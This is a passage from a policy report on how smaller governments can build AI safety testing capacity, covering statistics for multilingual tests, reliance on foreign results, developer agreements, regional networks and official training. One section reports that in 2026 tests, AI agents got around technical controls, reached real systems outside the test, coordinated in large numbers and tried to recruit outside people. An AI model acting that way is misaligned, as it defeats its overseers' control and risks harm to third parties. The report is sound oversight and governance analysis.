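Here p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. The standard error is 0.0097 for English and 0.0145 for the national language. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which gives 5 percent plus or minus 1.9 percentage points for English and 12 percent plus or minus 2.8 points for the national language.

The agency cares most about the difference, which is 7 points. If the two sets of prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.0097² + 0.0145²), or 0.0175. That gives an interval of plus or minus 3.4 points, from 3.6 to 10.4.

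But the team used the same prompts in both languages. A cleverly worded request for a fake invoice is likely to work in either language, so the two results tend to move together, and a formula that treats them as unrelated usually overstates the uncertainty. A paired test looks at the prompts on which the languages differ. Suppose 20 prompts drew unsafe answers in both. Then b = 40 prompts failed only in the national language and c = 5 only in English, and the standard error of the difference is:

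SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This comes to 0.013, and the interval narrows to 2.6 points either way, from 4.4 to 9.6. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the split of 40 to 5 with 45 tosses of a fair coin, which would almost never come out so uneven by chance. The whole interval lies above the three-point threshold, so under its own rule the agency should launch in English only.

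With 100 prompts and the same two rates, the unpaired interval would run from slightly below zero to almost 15 points, so the agency would learn very little. Several hundred prompts is a sensible minimum for detecting a gap of this size.

These intervals don't account for bad translations or grading mistakes. If the team had used a machine grader that disagreed with people as often as the one in the Japanese test, its mistakes could be larger than the 7-point gap. More prompts wouldn't help, because the grader would keep making the same mistakes.

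Most of the cost is labour. Three models, two languages and 500 prompts produce 3,000 answers. If two graders each spend three minutes on every answer, grading takes 300 hours in total, or about four working weeks each. If translating a prompt takes ten minutes and checking it takes five, translation adds 125 hours. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) and 600 tokens an answer, running the models costs only $36. Models that reason at length before they answer could cost ten times as much, or $360, which is probably still less than the pay for 300 hours of grading. If people graded only 600 of the answers and used them to check and correct a machine grader, their grading time would fall to 60 hours, which would make a yearly test of several models realistic for a team with other work.

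### Relying on foreign results

Reliance means basing a national decision on another body's assessment while keeping responsibility for the decision. Medicines regulators face the same pressure and have done this for years, because few countries can afford to examine every new drug from scratch. *Timely access to quality-assured medicines worldwide* (2022) describes reliance as a way to save effort, money and time without giving up national sovereignty.

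The World Health Organization runs a procedure for this purpose. A regulator with strict standards, such as the European Medicines Agency, shares its full assessment and inspection reports with national regulators under confidentiality agreements. These regulators check that the manufacturer is offering them the same product, then aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve it. According to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, 47 countries had joined by December 2022.

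Good evidence shows that reliance saves time. South Africa's regulator took 446 days to authorise new medicines through shortened reviews based on others' work, compared with 619 through full reviews. For generics, the technical review took 122 days compared with 272. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* shows that some of the saving came from companies answering the regulator's questions sooner.

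A shared assessment doesn't speed up every regulator's decision. In a pilot that gave 19 countries the same file on a new use for an existing cancer medicine, Oman decided in a week instead of the usual eight months, but Nigeria took seven months against a standard of three. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* lists Nigeria's time saving as zero. Long delays remain in most countries for most medicines, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*.

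AI testers can't yet rely on each other's results the way medicines regulators do. A regulator that relies on a foreign review gets the full report, while a government outside the Network usually gets a summary. A developer can also change a model overnight and keep its name, whereas a batch of tablets stays the same after approval. And the regulator still has the legal power to refuse the medicine, but a testing team can refuse a model only if its host body has that power.

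Institutes publish software, guidance, research and some test results. The British findings also appear in the reports developers release with new models, as Kahn notes, but the developer chooses what to include. At the Network's first meeting, members promised to share findings from their own tests with each other "as appropriate", which leaves each free to refuse.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how the British and American institutes might decide what to share with the Network. By default, they would share their software, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of incidents, and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case on post-release test results and on detailed methods, because a method for drawing out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. They would normally withhold pre-release results,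 access to unreleased models, and reports of cyber incidents at developers. The proposal suggests what an outsider can reasonably request, though it doesn't describe what institutes currently do. An outsider would have a fair chance of getting the rules that graders followed in a published test, but almost no chance of getting results for a model due out next month.

A foreign result fits local use only if the conditions match. Before relying on one, the team should ask:

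- Did the testers use the same model version, from the same host, with the same safety filters?
- Did they test in the languages that local users speak?
- Did they test the model alone, or a product with similar instructions, data and tools?
- How many prompts did they use, and did people check the grading?
- Could the developer choose which results to publish?

Test results showing that a model is dangerous apply across countries more reliably than results showing that it is safe. If the British institute finds that a model can break into a company's network, that finding matters everywhere. But if it finds that the same model refuses to help fraudsters in English, the model may still behave differently in Amharic, or inside a local product with different instructions. A country can act on a foreign warning straight away, but it should repeat at least part of a reassuring test in its own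 setting.

Governments could copy the medicines regulators' written procedure without waiting for an international scheme. The procedure would name the institutes whose results the government accepts, set a deadline for decisions, and require a short check that the model and its use match those tested. It would also require a record of who made each decision and why. The deadline would need to be in weeks, since local firms may have stopped using a model by the time its results are six months old.

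### Agreements with developers

A government can also ask a developer directly for access. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced a signed agreement with NASK, the Polish state research institute, "to explore collaboration" on AI safety and security. NASK set up an AI safety research centre in December 2024, and OpenAI calls it Poland's AI safety institute. Poland isn't in the Network, so the centre is probably one of the small hosted units left out of international counts.

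Poland's NASK and OpenAI plan to work on testing advanced models, finding their weaknesses and improving safeguards. But EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no budget, schedule, first projects or test methods, and named no models for NASK to assess. The announcement also doesn't show that Polish testers will see a model before its release. South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June with a clearer local purpose, to develop tests that suit the Korean language and society, according to VOI's *South Korea Partners with OpenAI, Joins Global AI Security Club*. OpenAI's longer partnerships with Britain and the United States have included joint red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse and security tests of whole products, which OpenAI says led to fixes.

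NASK has a conflict of interest. Its emergency response team, CERT Polska, has had access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models since July. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*, reports that the models helped the team find six vulnerabilities in widely used router software, all since fixed. The access is valuable to Poland, and OpenAI decides whether it continues. NASK may have to criticise a company whose tools its emergency team uses every day, or investigate an attack that used one of that company's models. OpenAI is also promoting its own proposals for international testing standards, and partnerships with public institutes help it do so.

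There is no sign that NASK has softened a finding, and refusing the access would have left Polish networks less safe. Still, a country that wants a similar deal can reduce the conflict of interest. It can publish the agreement, including any free access or money, and keep the people who use the developer's tools separate from those who test its models. Its testers should run the same tests on competing models. The agreement should let them publish after a fixed period, and should let the developer correct factual and security errors but not block publication. The testers should also keep an ordinary paid account so they can still test the developer's models if it ends the partnership after a bad report.

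### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can itself do harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute each reported that AI agents had taken actions in tests that went beyond what the operators intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a UK minister's statement to parliament on 7 September, describes in general terms what happened. The agents worked on a set task for hours or days with little or no supervision. Some got around technical controls and reached real systems outside the test. In one case hundreds of agents coordinated over several days, and some agents tried to get people outside the test to act for them.

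The testers had made this easier, in some cases by misconfiguring the test environment, setting a task that was impossible to complete as instructed, or deliberately reducing the safeguards. Some agents had been told they were in a simulation, and they kept acting as if this were true after they reached the real internet. The British institute had switched on internet access on purpose in its own test. It stopped the work and published an investigation, and it is adding tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and stronger isolation.

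Narayan, the minister for AI, told parliament that existing security practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. This may be true, but Narayan has an interest in presenting the failures as avoidable. If the practices were well known, it is more worrying that two leading developers and the best-funded institute all failed to follow them. A team of three with nobody on duty at night is unlikely to do better.

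Such a team should leave open-ended agent tests, especially hacking tests, to institutes with isolated networks and staff to watch them. It can still test agents with simulated tools, as the Network did in its third exercise, where a "bank transfer" only changed a number in a file. The computer running the test should have no real passwords and no internet connection except to the model. The team should also limit time and spending, and have someone present who can stop the run. Simulated tools make the test less realistic, and a few agents in the exercise seemed to notice that the setting was artificial. That seems acceptable for a government team, because its government would have to answer for an agent that broke into a foreign company's computers.

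## Sharing capacity with other countries

A government that can't pay for isolated test networks, or find enough native speakers to grade answers, can look for other governments with the same problem. They can share as little as a reading list or as much as an authority that fines developers. More extensive arrangements do more for their members, but they take more money and time to build and take some decisions away from national governments.

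| Form | What members pay | What they get | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of documents | Staff time | Guidance, test software, published results | Each government | AI Playbook for Small States |
| Bilateral agreement | A contact person, travel, sometimes a joint project | Advice, staff visits, perhaps unpublished findings | The two governments | Germany's statements with Britain and France |
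| Regional network with a secretariat | Contributions or the host's money, plus officials' time | Common guidance, training, contacts | Usually all members by consensus | ASEAN AI Safety Network |
| Joint institute | A yearly share of the budget, seconded staff | Tests and research that few members could do alone | A board, while members keep their legal powers | Pacific Aviation Safety Office |
| Supranational authority | A share of a common budget and some national power | Binding decisions on developers | The authority, under common law | EU AI Office |

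The simplest form of sharing is published guidance, which countries can use without negotiation. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda published the AI Playbook for Small States, which collects the experience of countries in the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 UN members. An official could use it to learn how a country of similar size had approached its AI strategy or found trained people. But it was published before AI agents were in wide use, and any such document will lack information about the newest models.

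A bilateral agreement gives an official someone to call. But a country with no testers has little to offer in return, except perhaps tests in its own languages, so the stronger partner may lose interest after signing.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Singapore, one of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), has a staffed AI safety institute. In January 2025 ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Malaysian project for a regional AI safety network. Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year, and its digital ministry ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to a release from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK TO ADVANCE AI SAFETY* (2025).

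ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The declaration's opening lines reaffirm a shared interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary written for civil society groups, lists the network's planned functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing disciplines together and helping members develop safeguards. The network is also meant to support two older bodies, the meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance. Civil society groups, universities and companies are to take part as partners.

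No published description of ASEAN AI SAFE mentions testing models, so even if it went to plan, it would not be an AI safety institute in the usual sense. It could still help members that have no testers, for instance by passing on Singapore's methods, but somebody in each country would have to run the tests.

*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025) describes a plan in which a secretariat in Malaysia would run the programmes and a governing council of senior officials from the member states would set the direction. The leaders left it to their ministers to work out a sustainable funding model. Malaysia was to bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers' meeting in January 2026.

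The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) affirms the members' commitment to put the network into operation, but it gives no budget, staff number or opening date and does not record approval of a detailed proposal. It calls the network "newly established", but at a meeting with Japan in Hanoi, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said the network "will be established this year", according to ASEAN. On 17 January Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026)).

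The opening of the network's headquarters has been delayed. Two days after the declaration, Gobind promised it for early 2026 (Engku Ab Latif (2025), in *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*). On 18 July 2026 the secretary-general told an audience in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). So nearly nine months after the declaration, ASEAN AI SAFE had a host city and a plan, but it did not formally exist and had done only preparatory work. ASEAN's guides on AI governance and on generative AI, which members can already use, predate the declaration. The digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027, and a budget with named contributors would be the most useful thing they could publish.

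ASEAN's usual ways of working explain some of the delay. Members decide by consensus. Under the ASEAN Charter, they also contribute equally to the secretariat in Jakarta, so its budget stays near what the poorest members are willing to pay. If ASEAN AI SAFE were funded the same way, it would be small. If Malaysia or outside donors paid instead, they would have more say over its work.

Outside funding may be available for the network. The digital ministers' 2026 plan with the World Bank includes collaboration with the network, and the ministers expect more cooperation with South Korea on AI safety. ASEAN also has its own Digital Fund, whose predecessor paid for a dialogue between governments and companies on AI. But such funding tends to be for fixed-term projects, so it may not cover the salaries a secretariat needs every year.

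The ASEAN Regional CERT, a cybersecurity body that connects the members' computer emergency response teams, has got further. All members and the ASEAN Secretariat have been on its information-sharing platform since May 2025, though in January 2026 ministers still described the CERT as moving towards full operation. Its organisers got the platform working while they settled the rest. Their task was also easier because national teams already existed, whereas most ASEAN countries have nobody whose job is to test AI models.

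ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) proposed a different order for the AI network. The Kuala Lumpur think tank wanted to start with definitions, guidelines and risk assessment, move on to training and pilot projects, and finally set up a lasting network of governments and other groups. It also warned that so many participants could bring conflicting interests and prolonged deliberations. Starting with definitions seems likely to lead to both, and ASEAN already had one guide on AI governance and another on generative AI by the time the leaders signed. A pilot test in Malay or Vietnamese would have shown sooner what the members disagree about in practice.

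### Australia's offer to the region

At the ASEAN summit in Manila on 16 November 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital cooperation package for Southeast Asia. It is meant to reduce regulatory and technical barriers to digital trade, develop AI safety standards and help train a digital workforce. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) found that Albanese's remarks gave little detail about how Australia would fund or carry out the package.

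Australia can show its neighbours how it joined a testing exercise before it had an institute. Its proposed standards are less ready to share. They would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and keep security controls in place at every stage of development. The Australian government plans to bring them to parliament in early 2027, and Southeast Asian officials who adopted them before they passed would be adopting a draft that Australian legislators may change.

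China is another partner with its own ideas. In Shanghai, Kao praised its Global AI Governance Initiative and looked forward to closer coordination with China on standards and safety norms. ASEAN may gain by accepting help from both countries, but a secretariat with a few staff would struggle to judge two sets of standards and may end up following whichever partner pays for its training. The members could guard against this by agreeing on what they want to test before they accept any partner's testing standard.

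### The proposal for an African institute

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025), a group of 25 researchers and practitioners proposed one AI safety institute for the whole of Africa. The institute is the second point of a five-point plan. The other four are human rights protections, public AI literacy, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union (AU).

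They give two main reasons. The first is that some risks are especially serious in Africa. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. In Ghana, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments around a presidential election. Governments are also using AI for development goals, often with systems built for other societies. For example, a credit model that doesn't account for informal work may exclude a large part of the population.

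The other reason is that few African governments have begun to deal with these risks. The Global Index on Responsible AI assessed 41 African countries, largely on evidence from late 2021 to late 2023. It found work on safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of them, counting work by private groups as well as governments. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. Several countries have published policies since then, so the number is probably higher now. More countries have laws that a regional institute could help regulators apply to AI. Of Africa's 54 countries, 36 have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

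The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and propose policies. It would work through a network of scholars and practitioners across the continent and set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It would also represent African priorities in international discussions, building on Kenya's seat in the Network.

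Segun and colleagues emphasize compute, the processing power needed to run and train models. Less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, which they say makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. They want the institute to secure access to advanced compute for these evaluations. The institute would certainly need that access to test agents for hours at a time, or to run the largest downloadable models on its own machines. A language test can start without it, since nearly all the cost is translation and grading.

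Testing in 25 languages may therefore be more affordable than the institute's hardware. If translating and checking a prompt takes 15 minutes, a set of 500 prompts takes 125 hours for one language and 3,125 hours for 25, or roughly two people's work for a year. Two graders spending three minutes each on every answer would then need another 1,250 hours in total per model. That is too much work for most single ministries but modest for a continent, and a machine grader checked against people could reduce it. Choosing which languages to include is harder. Segun and colleagues warn that commercial interest in a few African languages could create new linguistic hierarchies, and a shared institute would also be tempted to favor a few languages if its largest members paid most of the budget.

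The plan calls for funding from companies and non-profits as well as governments. The institute is to be "well-resourced", but its description doesn't specify a budget, host country or governing body. Matching the American centre's budget of $10 million a year would cost each of the AU's 55 members about $182,000 a year if they paid equal shares. In practice, the AU charges larger economies more. The amount is small for Egypt or Nigeria, and even a poor member could probably afford its reduced share. Getting all 55 governments to pay every year would be harder, so starting with five or six willing countries would be more realistic.

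The AU's 2024 strategy calls for technical standards, a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI and peace. The AU has since appointed the expert group. Since the proposal came out, Eswatini has launched its AI standards centre, and Kenya's technology envoy has worked on an AI safety declaration with foreign partners. Either effort could later become part of a continental institute. An institute that opened in one of these countries could borrow its first staff from that country and from universities elsewhere, as Germany's nucleus borrowed staff from two agencies.

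### What the EU AI Office does for its members

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the common EU budget pays for it. A member state such as Malta benefits from its work without founding an institute or paying a separate fee.

Under the EU's AI Act, only the Commission may enforce the rules on providers of general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

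The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an online interface or to its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No AI safety institute has comparable powers, and Malta on its own would have little leverage over a large American developer.

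Each country keeps much of the work. National authorities supervise most AI products, including those that employers, schools and welfare offices use, although the AI Office handles some products whose maker also built the underlying model. The Act does not cover defence or national security. A national cybersecurity agency that wants to know how a new model helps attackers must find out for itself or ask a partner.

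If a national authority is investigating a high-risk product and can't get the information it needs about the model inside it, the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This gives the authority an advantage over a government that can only write to the developer, which may not answer. But 30 days is too long if a clinic's chatbot is giving wrong doses, and the authority still needs someone who knows enough to write the request.

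Each member state also has a representative on the European AI Board, which advises on how to apply the Act. Member states can call on a panel of independent experts, sometimes for a fee. A small country's representative can read the same papers as France's, but needs a technical colleague at home to have anything to add.

Few other regions could copy the AI Office, because it depends on a single market, common courts and powers that members have transferred to shared institutions over decades. Neither ASEAN nor the AU can order a company to change its product throughout the region. Their members could still agree that each national regulator will act on a regional tester's findings, which would give the tester some of the AI Office's influence without a new treaty.

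### The United Nations

The UN has more members than any regional body but offers less technical help. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where all governments can take part. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Kao, it closed with the message that success would depend on what governments do before they meet again in 2027. A country can use both by reading the panel's work and sending a diplomat to the Dialogue, but neither will test AI models for it.

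Funding is less developed. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General proposed a global fund to help developing countries obtain AI skills, data and computing power, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion from voluntary contributions. Safety testing could use all of these resources, but the fund's purpose is so broad that most of the money may well go to AI adoption. A government that hopes to use the fund for safety should have a small, costed project ready, such as a shared language test, because a general request for "capacity" will compete with requests for data centres.

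For now, the UN system gives practical help mainly through agencies that work with one country or region at a time. UNESCO offers its readiness questionnaire. According to ASEAN, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, directly helps individual ASEAN members with digital projects. These agencies know how to train officials and write strategies, but they may be less able to supply people who can test a frontier model.

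Some small states want the UN to do more. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)). An institution with universal membership would give countries outside the Network a seat, but it would also include governments that disagree sharply about what AI should be allowed to do. Testing standards are the more promising part of the proposal, because countries that disagree about whether to ban a model can still agree on how to measure it.

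### A lesson from aviation

Pacific island states faced a similar shortage of specialists in aviation safety. International rules require every country to supervise the safety of its airlines and airports, but a country with a few small aircraft can't keep a full team of inspectors busy. A 2004 treaty created the Pacific Aviation Safety Office, whose inspectors work for several countries in turn. They advise each government, which issues the licences and remains responsible for safety. Relying on shared staff in this way suits AI testing rather well.

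The office expected to earn much of its income by charging members for inspections, but this brought in too little to support it. From 2013 the World Bank paid for a project to reform it. The office has survived, so small states can keep a joint technical body going for two decades, though this one needed a donor's help to do so.

An AI institute that charged for each test would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because governments must have their airlines inspected but don't have to order tests of chatbots. The poorest members would order the fewest tests, though they may need them most. Fixed yearly contributions, larger for richer members, would let the institute keep its staff between requests. If ten governments shared a team that cost $500,000 a year, for example, they would pay $50,000 each on average, which may be less than the cost of hiring one good specialist.

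### What pooling gains and loses

The best argument for sharing capacity is scale. A second country can use a test without making it less useful to the first, and a larger team can have someone on duty at weekends and keep working if its best member leaves for a foreign company.

Sharing might also improve a region's bargaining power. According to Kao, ASEAN's digital economy passed $300 billion in sales in 2025, so a developer has good commercial reasons to answer a question from all 11 members together. But ASEAN AI SAFE is voluntary, and its secretariat can't promise that any member will stop buying from a developer that refuses to answer. Bargaining power depends on what members are prepared to do together, so even three central banks that agreed to ask the same questions before approving a model would have more of it than a network of 11 countries with no common position.

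The strongest objection to a regional body is the time it takes to set up. The ministers endorsed Malaysia's project in January 2025, but the network had still not formally opened 18 months later. Developers released several generations of models in that time. Germany's nucleus, by contrast, had started work within two months of a national decision. A country that waits for a regional body before hiring anyone could easily lose two years.

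Secrecy is harder to fix. If a joint institute finds that a model can break into the payment software used by one member's banks, that member may not want its neighbours to know before the banks have repaired it. Some neighbours are rivals, and some have officials with links to criminals. The institute needs rules on who sees an urgent finding first, but even with such rules, members will probably handle their most sensitive cases at home.

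Governments may also not want anyone to examine their own systems. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about police facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda. The Ugandan police claimed that the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. An institute that answers to a board of governments would struggle to investigate such a system in a member state. A network that includes universities and civil society groups has a better chance of raising the subject, if those groups and universities can publish without the board's approval.

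Members of a shared body can want different things from it. Singapore already has an institute that tests AI systems and may want common standards, while Laos may only need someone to explain a foreign test result. Members with skilled staff also tend to set the agenda, because they send people who are able to write it. Reserving some posts for nationals of countries without such an institute would let them influence the work and later take their skills home.

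A host country gains jobs and influence, and the other members become dependent on it. If a new Malaysian government lost interest in AI safety, the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur could lose its building or its budget within a year. The members can reduce this risk by keeping copies of all tests and data in at least two countries and agreeing in advance who would take over. These steps take little effort when the body is founded but can be almost impossible to arrange once a dispute has begun.

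On balance, pooling works best for tests, guidance and training, which countries can use at different times and without revealing much about themselves. National governments should still handle urgent incidents and orders to companies, unless their region has an authority like the EU's. A government can join a shared project and keep its own small team.

### Telling a working arrangement from a declaration

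An official deciding whether to join or rely on a regional body can start by asking who works there. The answer should include names, full-time posts and the date when funding for those posts ends. Members of a governing council don't count as staff, because they have other jobs and may meet only a few times a year. As of July 2026, ASEAN AI SAFE could not yet pass this check.

The next thing to look for is published work, such as a test set, a report on a named model or a timely warning. Communiqués don't count, nor do guides that another body wrote before the network existed. It helps to pick one document and ask an official in a member state how it has been used and by whom.

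A sharing arrangement is best judged by what its weakest member received last year. The ASEAN Regional CERT has connected every member to its platform, which is a good start, but access alone doesn't show that a member has benefited. The platform would have proved useful if Laos or Timor-Leste had sent a report through it, received an answer and blocked an attack as a result. The AI Office could show the same if a small member's regulator got the information it asked for and used it to correct a product. An African institute would have to show that it had tested models in languages with little commercial value, and that a ministry had changed a system because of the results.

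## Training officials and specialists

A shared test set or a warning from a foreign institute is useful only if someone in the country can act on it. That requires a few specialists, dozens of regulators and purchasing officers, and the few senior leaders who make decisions in an emergency. Many officials have already started using AI without training. Bhutan's civil service commission surveyed more than 2,700 officials in 54 agencies and found that about two-thirds used AI at least occasionally, according to The Star's *AI skills gap in Bhutan’s civil service shows urgent training need* (2025). *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025), a report by Apolitical, an online learning platform for governments, includes a poll of 304 public servants in which 82 percent used generative AI at work but only 25 percent had received any training in it.

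### What each group must be able to do

A single course for everyone would waste most people's time because their jobs require different skills. A minister doesn't need to calculate a standard error, for example, while an engineer needs to learn how to run tests, which three days on ethical principles wouldn't teach. The hours in this table are rough estimates for a government starting from nothing, not an established standard.

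| Group | Time | Content | Test of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior decision-makers | 6 hours in the first year, then a two-hour exercise every year | Who can confirm a warning, who can stop a system, what else would stop | A crisis exercise without notice, scored by observers |
| Regulators and buyers | 40 hours over ten weeks | Reading evaluations, basic statistics, contract terms | Finding planted faults in a test report and gaps in a contract |
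| Technical staff | 480 hours, or 12 weeks full-time | Writing prompts, running and grading tests, keeping agents isolated | A colleague repeats the trainee's test from the records and gets a matching result |

Ministers and heads of agencies mainly need to know what questions to ask. AI Safety Asia (2026), which trains officials across the region, raised some of the right ones at a summit in India in February, including who verifies claims about a system and who is responsible when no ministry seems to be in charge. A scenario from the same event would make a good exercise. In it, an autonomous infrastructure system operates in one country, runs on servers in another and affects people in a third.

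In the exercise, the minister receives a short message about a fault, and half an hour later a second that contradicts it. Observers note whether the minister asks who has confirmed the fault, which organisations in the country use the system, who has the legal power to stop it, and when to review the decision. A minister who spends the half hour asking only how the model works should fail, however good the questions. Senior people also benefit from breaking a chatbot's safeguards themselves. AI Safety Asia includes a jailbreaking exercise in a session for legislators, and half an hour of this probably teaches more about safeguards than a lecture.

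Regulators and buyers rarely run tests, but they have to judge tests that others run. Their exam could be to find five faults planted in a realistic test report, such as an outdated model version, an automated grader whose scores nobody compared with human graders' scores, or a firm conclusion drawn from 60 answers. Four out of five would be a reasonable pass mark.

The second half of the examination is a draft contract with missing terms. A good candidate would add advance notice of model updates, the buyer's right to test the product and publish the results, a period for which the supplier must keep logs, a deadline for reporting incidents, and the right to suspend the service without penalty. Standards Australia's *Responsible AI Training* describes free workshops on an AI management standard and risk management, planned for eight Southeast Asian countries in 2025. The workshops are useful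 background for buyers, but a management standard covers whether a company has sound procedures, and buyers also need to find out how the product behaves.

The technical course assumes that trainees can already program. They could spend six weeks on coursework and six on a real evaluation with an experienced tester. A colleague could then repeat the trainee's evaluation, which is a demanding exam because it exposes missing settings and vague grading rules that a written exam would not. The examiner can also hide a mistake in the grading software and see whether the trainee notices that the scores look wrong.

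### Courses, fellowships and secondments

AI Safety Asia says it has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 countries since 2024. That could mean anything from completing a fellowship to attending an evening panel, so the total doesn't show how many people gained new skills. The organisation's fellowship is more substantial. It lasts 12 weeks and is for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia (Civic Tech Field Guide, *AISA Governance Academy*). The foundation Luminate committed $110,000 to the organisation's work for 12 months (Luminate, *DotAsia Foundation*, 2025).

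In Kenya, a research centre at Strathmore University runs a fellowship for policymakers and regulators. It had finished two cohorts by January 2026, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026). Other African institutions could also teach officials. Segun and colleagues' proposal for an African institute has contributors from the University of Cape Town, Research ICT Africa and Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. A ministry could pay such a centre to teach its regulators every year, which would also give the centre a reason to keep its teachers.

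UN courses are much shorter. Dhaka Tribune's *Govt, UNESCO launch AI governance training for civil servants* (2026) describes a three-day course in Bangladesh for senior officials, procurement staff and technology contacts from several ministries. In Egypt, UNESCO brought together more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries with European Commission funding, according to AI Spectrum India (2026). The UN's technology training centre for Asia and the Pacific (APCICT) ran a three-day course in Manila at the request of the Philippine Senate. APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants* describes that course as a mix of trustworthy AI and prompt writing. The two-day version for senior officials in Turkmenistan concentrates on governance, oversight and risk, according to APCICT's *AI Essential for Policymakers and Civil Servants* (2026).

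A course of two or three days is long enough to give a minister the six hours of training they need and a regulator a good start, but it is too short to train a tester. Even a course that covers "evaluation" may not help to train one. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* describes a fellowship for 20 British civil servants. The fellowship's session on evaluation was about whether an AI tool has the desired effect, which is a good question for a buyer but a different one from whether the tool can do harm.

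For technical staff, the closest match is philanthropically funded training in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about $140,000 for in-person bootcamps, according to its *ML4Good* (2025). It also gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, a programme that teaches machine-learning engineering for safety work (grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025)). ARENA publishes its course materials free online, so an engineer in any country can work through them with a colleague. The course covers understanding and testing models, so a government would have to add material on local languages, procurement and the law.

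Officials would learn the most from a secondment, in which they work at an existing institute for some months, but this is also the hardest arrangement to get. An institute that handles unreleased models has good reasons to keep foreign officials away from them. Institutes don't appear to publish how many foreign officials they host. A government will probably have a better chance if it asks for its official to work on released models, for example on a language test, and offers something in return. The official should come home with a finished test, the software to run it and a contact who will answer questions. Taking part in a joint testing exercise, as Kenya did, can be a cheaper substitute.

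### What is known about results

Training organisers mostly count attendance. Apolitical's headline figure of 100,000 public servants includes everyone who visited its AI training site, while just over 62,000 had enrolled in a course. The United Arab Emirates made one of these courses compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees, and 50.5 percent of those enrolled had finished it after two months. That is fast, but finishing a course isn't evidence of having learned from it.

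Tests before and after a course can measure changes in knowledge if the same people take both. *AI Advocate* (2026) reports that the share of participants with full marks rose from 45.8 to 61.7 percent after four training sessions. But these shares represent 21 and 50 people, so about 46 people took the first test and 81 took the second. If they are treated as two separate groups, the difference is 16 percentage points, give or take 18, so the improvement could be due to chance. It could also reflect differences in who took the second test.

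What people learn in training also fades. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of cybersecurity courses in which people did better on quizzes straight after training, but four or five months later did no better than they had before it.

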